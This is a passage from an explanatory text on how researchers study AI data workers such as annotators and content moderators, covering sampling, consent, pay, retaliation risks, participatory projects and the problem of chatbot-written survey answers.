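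Researchers can also do the tasks themselves, as Miceli and Posada did on the Venezuelan platforms and Chandhiramowuli did at the price-comparison start-up in Bangalore. This shows them what the work demands, and they may notice things that workers consider too ordinary to mention, such as sore eyes in the first week. But a researcher with a university salary can stop whenever the work becomes unpleasant, so doing the tasks doesn't show what it is like to need the money.

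The table compares these routes, and adds unions, which helped researchers find many of the African content moderators discussed earlier.

| Route | Who is reached | Who is missed | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid task | Active account holders who do surveys | Expelled workers, people below the rating threshold, office staff | The platform, and the researcher who sets the filters |
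| Online groups and referrals | Workers who know other workers | People who work alone | Group moderators, then participants |
| Recruitment agency | People the agency can find and persuade | People outside its contacts | The agency |
| Company management | Current staff on approved projects | Former staff, and everyone at firms that refuse | Managers, and sometimes clients |
| Training centres and charities | Trainees, trainers and their contacts | Self-taught workers, and people who gave up early | Course coordinators |
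| Doing the tasks | The researcher | Everyone whose circumstances differ from the researcher's | The platform or employer |
| Unions and campaigns | Members and people with grievances | Contented workers, and those afraid to be identified | Organisers |

### Fieldwork by video call

Many of these studies moved online because of the pandemic. Video calls let researchers cover more places, and workers at home can talk without a supervisor nearby. But people with unreliable connections are harder to reach this way. A Venezuelan worker whose electricity failed every afternoon would lose tasks and might also miss the interview, so remote research probably understates the problems that poor infrastructure causes.

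Researchers also see much less on a video call than on a visit. Wang and her co-authors say that relying on calls stopped them from examining how the tasks affected people. A camera pointed at someone's face would miss details such as the keyboard shortcuts that Anand taped to his wall in India. Tubaro and colleagues went to Madagascar because online methods are poorly suited to studying companies with offices.

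### What a small sample can and cannot show

A few interviews can show that something happens and how it works. Microsoft's *Extensive crowdsourcing study reveals surprising results in reversal of platform design assumptions* reports that Gray and Suri's team had not planned to measure how often workers shared tasks, and did so only because interviewees had told them about it. Interviews also showed that workers had networks, but estimating their extent required Yin and colleagues' map of more than 10,000 people.

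Small samples are better for discovering practices than for measuring how common they are. If one worker in ten shares an account, a random sample of 25 has a 93 per cent chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.9²⁵). If only one in a hundred does, the chance falls to 22 per cent. So 25 interviews will probably reveal a common practice but cannot rule out a rare one. Snowball samples usually do worse, because 25 friends of friends may all have had similar experiences.

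Proportions are much less reliable. Of the 25 Indian annotators, 22 (88 per cent) had been promoted at least once. Even if the sample had been random, the share among all annotators could plausibly be anywhere from about 69 to 97 per cent. Because it was not random, the true share could also lie outside that range. It could be much lower, for example, if the agency rarely came across people who had left before their first promotion.

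Readers can still apply a small study's findings elsewhere if they look at how the process works instead of at the percentages. For example, the quota that hurt Venezuelans with slow connections would probably hurt workers with slow connections in any country where people competed on speed for a limited number of tasks. Tubaro and colleagues deliberately chose very different countries, which helped them find several ways of organising data work. They say that such case studies are less suited to testing cause and effect.

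Interviews are also the best way to learn what the work means to the people doing it, as with the two French workers who circled vegetables.

### Saturation, triangulation and contrary cases

Saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes, is one of several ways qualitative researchers test their conclusions without a random sample. It can justify ending interviews, but only with the kind of person interviewed so far. Twenty interviews with people who label road images might reach saturation without revealing anything about people who label medical scans. In their methods sections, Miceli and Posada, Wang and her co-authors, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, and Rahman and Sultana do not report reaching saturation.

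Triangulation means checking a finding against different kinds of evidence. All four teams did this to some extent, and Tubaro and colleagues use the term for their combination of questionnaires, interviews and observation. Miceli and Posada could compare a requester's written instructions with a worker's account of them, which is a strong check because the documents do not depend on anyone's memory. Triangulation is weaker when the sources share a bias. For example, findings from a focus group and from interviews will probably agree if the participants in both came from the same Facebook group.

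Researchers can test an explanation by looking for people or events that do not fit it, then changing the explanation if they find any. None of the four teams describes doing this systematically, though some did parts of it. Wang and her co-authors tested whether the agency could explain why everyone in their sample was a graduate. Miceli and Posada report that one platform, Clickrating, invited workers' comments, which does not fit the general picture of obedience they present. They also left room for new themes when they went through the interviews, but they were partly looking for more evidence of patterns they had already seen in the instructions, and that kind of search is more likely to confirm the patterns than to correct them.

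### Who is missing

Most surveys of platforms miss people who have left the work, which could bias the results in either direction. The surveys will make conditions look too good if people left because they could not live on the pay, or make data work look too much like a dead end if they left for better jobs. Studies of Kenyan moderators have the opposite problem, since many of their participants had already left. Wang's agency found a mix of participants, with six of the 25 annotators looking for work at the time.

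Mechanical Turk has closed, so researchers can no longer reach its former workers by posting tasks there. More than 500,000 people had once signed up, according to Kauffman. Turkopticon's organisers and regular forum users will be the easiest to find, so future accounts of the platform may make its workers seem more organised than they were.

A study's choice of language also excludes some workers. Gray and colleagues analysed only surveys and interviews in English, and Wang and her co-authors interviewed in English too. An Indian worker who depended on a friend to explain English instructions would have been unlikely to take part, even though Gray and colleagues were studying exactly this kind of cooperation. More recent studies have used Spanish in Venezuela, Arabic in Egypt and Bengali in Bangladesh.

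Research now covers more countries than the early studies of Mechanical Turk did. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) reports that few workers there came from outside the United States and India, probably because Amazon paid people elsewhere only in gift cards. Some countries have still been studied very little. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* draws on many interviews in Madagascar but only a few in Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal. In Egypt, the same researchers surveyed platform workers, but at annotation companies they spoke only to managers, so their account of the young women working there comes from those managers.

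The gap left by firms that refuse access is the hardest to assess. Some may have bad conditions to hide, while others may have clients who forbid visitors. Neither Miceli and Posada nor Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report how many other companies turned them down, which would help readers judge how unusual the cooperative firm was. Workers at the other firms can still talk to researchers through groups, agencies or unions, and the five African moderators who used data protection law got some records without relying on their employers' goodwill.

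### Bad cases and approved cases

Critical researchers have sometimes studied data workers where conditions are worst, such as Venezuela during an economic collapse or Kenya during a lawsuit. These extreme cases help explain how harm happens, but they cannot show that data workers in general are badly off. Venezuela was still an important place to study, because Venezuelans had made up most of the workers on some platforms.

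Some studies are more favourable. In *Positives outweighing negatives*, D'Cruz and Noronha (2016) interviewed 24 Indian freelancers by telephone and reached the conclusion in the title. The freelancers found clients on the site now called Upwork and were not strictly data workers. Finding 24 contented freelancers also does not show that most are contented, just as finding a group of unhappy Venezuelans does not show that most are unhappy. A better test for bias is whether someone with the opposite experience could have joined the study. For example, a happy worker could have answered a call in a general Facebook group but would have had no reason to join a lawsuit.

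Critics of the industry make the opposite objection, that companies show researchers only what they want them to see. The managers at Data Futures were unlikely to suggest their worst projects. But they saw nothing odd about recording each annotator's output every hour, so they had little reason to hide it. Keeping up a pretence for 160 hours would also be hard. Researchers who rely on company access are much less likely to learn about sexual harassment or punishment for joining a union, because few people would describe these within earshot of a manager. At Sama, Muldoon and colleagues therefore used both interviews the company had arranged and others they found independently.

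Evidence is stronger when studies with different biases agree. In video calls for one study, annotators found through an agency described rising targets. Some were out of work, so they had no employer to protect. In another study, Chandhiramowuli saw clients pushing for faster work at centres whose managers had invited her in. Both studies found the same pressure, which is hard to explain by how either group was chosen. The studies are not fully independent, however, because Wang worked on both.

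### Answers written by language models

Researchers who post surveys as paid tasks now also have to consider whether a person wrote the answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a series of surveys with 250 responses in total, and judged that people had used language models for fewer than 10 per cent of responses on Prolific but more than 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a laboratory where up to 45 per cent of submissions showed clear signs of language model use, and where an alarming number of answers in one Prolific study seemed to come from bots. Some answers contained phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Most model-written answers are harder to spot, and the laboratory's estimates varied with the detection method.

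Some people paste a chatbot's answers into a survey, which is a different problem from a program completing the whole survey alone. Westwood (2025) built such a program and concluded in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that a coherent answer no longer proves that a human gave it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that this and similar warnings overstate the danger and mix up separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study that found little sign of infiltration so far. Some researchers on both papers work for Prolific or have advised it, so they have an interest in the answer. But Xu and Malkin, at a university in New Jersey, also found no programs completing their surveys alone, though many participants had used chatbots. AI agents are improving quickly, so that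 result may not hold for long.

Chatbot answers could be especially misleading in research on data work. A chatbot's description of a data worker's life will probably include low pay, vague instructions and unfair rejections, because published accounts often describe these problems. A few hundred such answers would seem to confirm the existing research without adding to it. They would also be unlikely to reveal anything new, whereas Gray and Suri's interviewees did so when they talked about sharing tasks.

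Xu and Malkin found that asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced chatbot use in their surveys but did not necessarily improve the data. They recommend recording keystrokes to see whether someone typed an answer or pasted it. These records need careful interpretation in international research, because a Venezuelan who wrote an answer in Spanish and pasted in a translation could look much like someone who had asked a chatbot to write it. A strict filter might then remove the workers with the weakest English, whom researchers already find hardest to reach.

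## What researchers owe the people they study

Researchers who study data workers gain publications and promotions, while the workers usually get a small fee or nothing. Milagros Miceli, who interviewed annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia in 2019, came to find this hard to defend. She writes in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* that she had won awards and built a career on their stories, but her research had not improved their working conditions. Few studies could raise anyone's wages, and a researcher who promised higher wages would be misleading people. But researchers decide what to pay participants and how much risk to ask them to take.

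### Consent when the fee matters

For *Whose AI Dream?*, Ding Wang and her co-authors paid a flat 1,500 rupees, about $20, to each of the 25 Indian annotators they interviewed. That came to about $34 an hour for a 35-minute interview and about $17 for a 70-minute one. Six of the annotators were looking for work, and some of them may have taken part mainly for the money.

People who need the money can still consent freely to an interview. Someone who would rather talk for an hour and be paid $20 than do neither is making a reasonable choice, and cutting the fee would only leave that person worse off. But participants who need the money may answer questions they would prefer to refuse, or accept risks they would otherwise avoid.

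Wang and her co-authors reduced the first danger by having a third party hold the fee in escrow. Participants knew they would receive the full amount however long they talked, so an annotator who disliked a question about her manager could stop after five minutes without losing any of it. She might still have wanted to please the recruitment agency, which could offer her other paid interviews.

Paying participants also does not remove their distress. Participants in *Activating the Annotator* (2026) earned 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour for labelling posts that were likely to be hateful. The researchers also invited them to describe their own experiences of marginalisation, and several wrote about discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers had warned them about offensive posts and let them withdraw at any time, but some may have found their own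 memories harder than the posts. The researchers accept that they built this strain into the study, and argue that others who use the method should count emotional labour as a burden on workers.

Participants' gratitude is weak evidence that they were treated fairly. The organisers of the feminicide workshops in *Reimagining Data Work* did not pay participants in the first workshop but paid those in later ones. Participants thanked them for the payments, which surprised some, but the organisers recognise that anyone who was unhappy may have kept quiet.

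### Names, pseudonyms and credit

Researchers normally hide participants' names to protect them, so a worker gets no credit for a good analysis. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes how members of the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces, handled this in different ways.

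Three content moderators at the outsourcing company Telus Digital in Germany made a podcast about their work on Facebook and Instagram. They used pseudonyms, had their voices distorted, and spoke German because their accents in English might have identified them. But they named Telus and Meta because they wanted their demands to reach those companies. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan data worker living in Colombia, published an animated film under her own name but, after consulting other workers, did not name the platforms that gave them work.

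Researchers can sometimes credit workers by username instead of legal name. Irani and Silberman, the founders of Turkopticon, cite a Mechanical Turk worker called "clickhappier" as the author of an analysis of the workforce, just as they would cite an academic. Using a username protects a worker from strangers, but probably not from a platform that can match the username to an account.

### Retaliation for speaking

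The Telus moderators had signed strict non-disclosure agreements. In their data-protection audit, Tighanimine and colleagues obtained two such agreements used by Sama. These treat information about employees and the company's operations as confidential, which the researchers say covers working hours and tasks. The restrictions last for five years after the worker leaves, and the company can seek a court order as well as money. A judge might refuse to enforce such broad terms, but a worker without a lawyer can hardly count on that.

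Some people have already lost work for speaking out. According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, companies have blacklisted several spokespeople for the African Content Moderators Union, and at least three members lack stable employment. Miceli and Dinika report that some migrants in Germany have residence permits that depend on their jobs, so they could also lose the right to stay if they were dismissed.

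In the Data Workers' Inquiry, local lawyers check every work before publication, and workers decide how much to reveal. These precautions have limits. The Telus moderators belonged to ver.di, a large German trade union, but it gave them no legal protection. Before a worker agrees to speak, researchers should therefore explain who, if anyone, would pay for a lawyer if the employer sued, and for how long.

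### Publishing workers' ways round the rules

Studies of platform work often describe tricks for which people could lose their accounts, such as the scripts Venezuelans wrote to get round a quota, or the phone numbers Bangladeshi freelancers hid in pictures. Publishing such details can show that a rule is unfair or unworkable, but it can also help the platform catch the people who trusted the researcher.

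Researchers can often make their argument without explaining how workers' tricks work. Readers can understand how the quota harmed Venezuelans by knowing that some evaded it, without knowing how the script worked. Researchers can also ask workers what to leave out, as Fuentes Anaya did with her peers, or wait until a trick no longer matters. Nobody can now lose a Mechanical Turk account because of an old study of account sharing, though someone using the same method on Clickworker could still lose theirs.

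However, research that leaves out all rule-breaking would be misleading. A worker who poses as American deceives clients, and a shared account can hide a child's work. A reasonable compromise is to report that the practice exists and whom it affects, but not how a platform could detect it.

### Researchers whose employers buy data work

Three Google Research employees wrote *Whose AI Dream?*, and Google buys a great deal of data work. One of them, Wang, also worked with researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology on Rothschild and colleagues' interviews with requesters. Sony's AI research division lists *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* among its publications, and Tighanimine and colleagues name Sony as a client of Sama.

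Company researchers may find it easier to reach the engineers who order data, and to persuade their employer to change its instructions or deadlines. They can also publish unwelcome findings. Wang and her co-authors, for example, concluded that annotation was "a systematic exercise of power" and that clients' priorities came before annotators' interests. Their conclusion is more convincing because it does not flatter companies like their employer.

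An employer's influence may be easier to see in the questions researchers ask. The summary of *Whose AI Dream?* describes a tension between annotators' hopes and "the need for high quality data at low cost". A trade union might have asked why the cost needed to be low. The methods section also leaves out whether Google was a client of any of the annotators' employers, information that would help readers judge the study.

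Universities have a similar conflict of interest, because academics also buy data work. Most of the requesters that Rothschild and colleagues interviewed were ordering data for research.

### What positionality statements do

In a positionality statement, researchers describe the parts of their own background, work and beliefs that may affect a study. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* includes an unusually specific one. Its three academic authors also work for PersonalData.IO, an organisation that promotes data rights, and the other five authors run the moderators' union. The statement lists these five authors' former employers and dates of employment, and includes their belief that they lost their jobs in retaliation for their advocacy.

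This helps readers know what to check. Of the 68 survey respondents who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama. Three of the union's five authors had also worked there, so the sample may partly reflect whom the authors knew. But disclosing this connection does not make the sample more balanced. A statement can also omit the most relevant fact, for example by giving a researcher's nationality but not their funder, and researchers may feel that they have dealt with a bias once they have admitted it.

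Positionality statements are more useful when they connect a researcher's background to a decision about the study. In the African project, union members changed the survey's pay brackets to fit local salaries. An academic in Switzerland might have got those brackets wrong.

### Who got the credit for Turkopticon

Researchers also have to deal with how others portray their work. In *Stories We Tell About Labor* (Irani and Silberman, 2016), Turkopticon's two designers criticise the publicity it received. Between 2009 and 2015, 15 news articles covered it, including one that called it "Union 2.0". Workers on a forum pointed out that the articles portrayed them as helpless and the designers as their rescuers, which Irani and Silberman call the "design savior complex".

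The articles missed how much workers themselves had built. Workers wrote the reviews that Turkopticon depended on, and they ran large forums of their own. In 2013 Irani and Silberman discovered what many workers already knew, that a worker called Miku had been running a copy of the site for times when the original was too slow.

Kristy Milland, who ran the forum TurkerNation, noticed a more serious problem, which was that reports of low pay attracted new requesters who expected to pay very little. Journalists had reported that workers earned $1 to $2 an hour, a figure from Irani and Silberman's informal surveys, because they expected it to shock readers. Some readers instead learned where to find cheap labour. The figure was useful evidence, but publishing it may have encouraged the low pay it was meant to expose.

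Irani and Silberman began refusing to help journalists who would not also interview workers. When a professor invited them to speak as experts in an online course, they suggested he ask workers instead, and Rochelle LaPlante, a forum moderator, agreed. They also turned down a start-up's offer to buy Turkopticon, because workers had created much of its value.

The two designers acknowledge that recognising workers' creativity does not change who profits from it. They are still the article's only authors, though they thank LaPlante for her comments.

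### The Data Workers' Inquiry, step by step

In participatory research, the people studied help choose the questions, gather the evidence and present the results. The term can also cover projects in which they only comment on a finished plan. The Data Workers' Inquiry gives workers much more control than that. It is modelled on a list of 100 questions that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880 because he believed that only they could fully describe their conditions.

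The organisers first looked for participants among data workers they already knew. Between 2023 and 2025 they recruited 25 people from ten countries. Participants had to do data work and be involved in some form of organising. Before anyone started, the organisers discussed the risks with them and offered to read through the contracts and consent forms together.

Miceli and colleagues paid workers €35 an hour, the wage of a junior academic researcher in Germany, where most of the organisers live. Each worked 50 to 70 hours over two to three months and earned €1,750 to €2,450. Even the lower amount was worth at least seven months' pay at Sama's lowest Kenyan salary in 2025. This sum is much harder to turn down than $20, and the work carries more risk than an interview. But a lower rate for Kenyans would have meant paying them less than Germans for the same research.

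After training in research methods, the workers chose their own questions and interviewed or surveyed their colleagues. Each had an adviser and a budget for paying interviewees, illustrators and other helpers. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator at Sama in Nairobi, began in a group with three co-workers, but they split up because they had different interests and some conflicts. She decided to study violence against migrant women at the company and their dependence on work visas.

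Ranta collected many interviews but struggled to turn them into a zine, a small illustrated magazine. The organisers helped her structure it and, with her agreement, hired a copy editor. Miceli worried about this kind of help and writes that each edit she suggested "felt like a small betrayal". Returning to stories of sexual violence distressed Ranta, so the organisers brought in a trauma therapist for her and the other workers. Miceli wishes they had done so earlier.

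The workers' freedom had limits, because the organisers had already decided that the project would be about exploitation and organising. One participant supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, which made the organisers wonder whether they had wrongly assumed that workers shared their politics.

The 25 workers produced and own 21 works, including podcasts, comics and written reports. Their licence lets anyone, including a company, reuse the works with credit, so a journalist can quote a worker's account without asking for another painful interview. The academic article about the method has seven authors, one of whom, Krystal Kauffman, is a data worker.

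The project also had some direct benefits. Ranta learned that a group of dismissed moderators, mostly migrant women, were stranded in Nairobi, and a fundraising campaign paid for 11 women to go home. Miceli accepts that the project could not change the conditions in which most data workers live.

### A map and survey made with a union

From August 2024 to March 2025, the African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.IO met online weekly to map the industry and survey its workers. They agreed on how to divide the funding. For the map, union members contributed what they knew about companies, and everyone searched public websites. For the survey, members described their experiences, the academics turned recurring problems into questions, and the union tested the questionnaire and sent it out. The academics analysed the 81 responses and discussed them with the union.

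The map includes firms that disguise what they do, thanks partly to union members' knowledge, but its figures for company size needed more checking. It lists one firm, Africashore, as having more than three million employees, which is not plausible. Only ten of the 17 companies it covers had active operations in Africa.

The survey found that people often worked longer than their contracts required. Twenty-seven of 61 respondents had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 said they worked more than eight hours. Low pay was the most common complaint, chosen by 56 of the 63 people who answered the question about problems, followed by emotional stress with 54. Of the 81 respondents, 67 were unemployed, so these figures mostly come from people describing a job they had lost. The survey covered their employment history, contracts and problems, so it reveals little about what they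 had valued in the work.

### Using data-protection law to get employers' records

The five moderators who demanded their records from Sama and Teleperformance relied on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The regulation can apply to companies with a European base even when the person lives elsewhere. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama had an office in the Netherlands.

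The workers read the companies' privacy policies and listed the data they knew their employer had collected. They wrote their requests with help from PersonalData.IO's data protection officer and sent them themselves. Companies normally have a month to reply. Both companies at first claimed that Kenyan law applied instead. Teleperformance made workers use an online form that sent them messages from a no-reply address, and one of its answers contained a broken link. The team sent up to three further requests where information was missing, but only one worker received more as a result. A sociologist then went through the files with each worker separately, and the workers chose which documents to share.

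Job titles in the records did not always match the actual work. Teleperformance's documents described two people as customer service representatives, although both had also moderated content. A description of one Sama worker's duties never used the words "content moderation" and did not mention disturbing material. A person who accepts such a job has not meaningfully agreed to watch violent videos. One Sama worker's contract was renewed twice for a year each time, then for a week, and then for three months. However, the article identifies this worker by the label of someone it elsewhere places at Teleperformance.

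The method works only if the employer has a European connection, and most workers would struggle to use it without legal help. The companies gave partial answers, but a court might not agree that the GDPR applied. Current employees could probably get more records than former ones, since Teleperformance said it had deleted some records of former staff, but they would risk more by asking.

### Objections and replies

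Activists are over-represented in these projects. Miceli and Dinika say that already being involved in a union, works council or similar group was a decisive condition for joining the Data Workers' Inquiry. Four of the five union members who co-wrote the African map and the audit also have their own works in the Inquiry's repository, so the three projects are not fully independent evidence.

The organisers reply that people with experience of organising understand the risks better and have contacts who can help them. This is a good reason to recruit them, but it does not make the results representative. The objection is serious for the survey's percentages but much weaker for the audit, because a worker's opinion of Sama would not have changed the wording of a contract they had already signed.

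Critics can also argue that advocacy affects the findings. The full title of the African mapping study refers to "digital apartheid", a charge that 81 questionnaires could not establish. Supporters can answer that company researchers have interests too, and that these projects are open about their aims. A more informative test is whether a study could have produced an answer its authors did not want. The survey produced one such result. Most respondents from Majorel, a company the union has criticised, reported working roughly their contracted hours.

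The most troubling objection to participatory research is that it adds to workers' labour and puts them in more danger. An annotator in Wang's study gave up about an hour, whereas Ranta spent weeks on distressing interviews. Academics may finish a project with another publication, while nobody in the industry may be willing to hire the workers who spoke publicly. DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues (2024) point out that such criticism of community-based work goes back decades, and cite a polemic by the social critic Ivan Illich.

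Fair pay, legal checks and therapy address part of this objection. Many of these workers were already campaigning and would have continued anyway, and the research gave them money and evidence. But workers can stay blacklisted long after a grant ends. Researchers can therefore also offer smaller paid roles, such as testing a questionnaire or giving one anonymous interview, to workers who want the research to happen but cannot risk being publicly associated with it.
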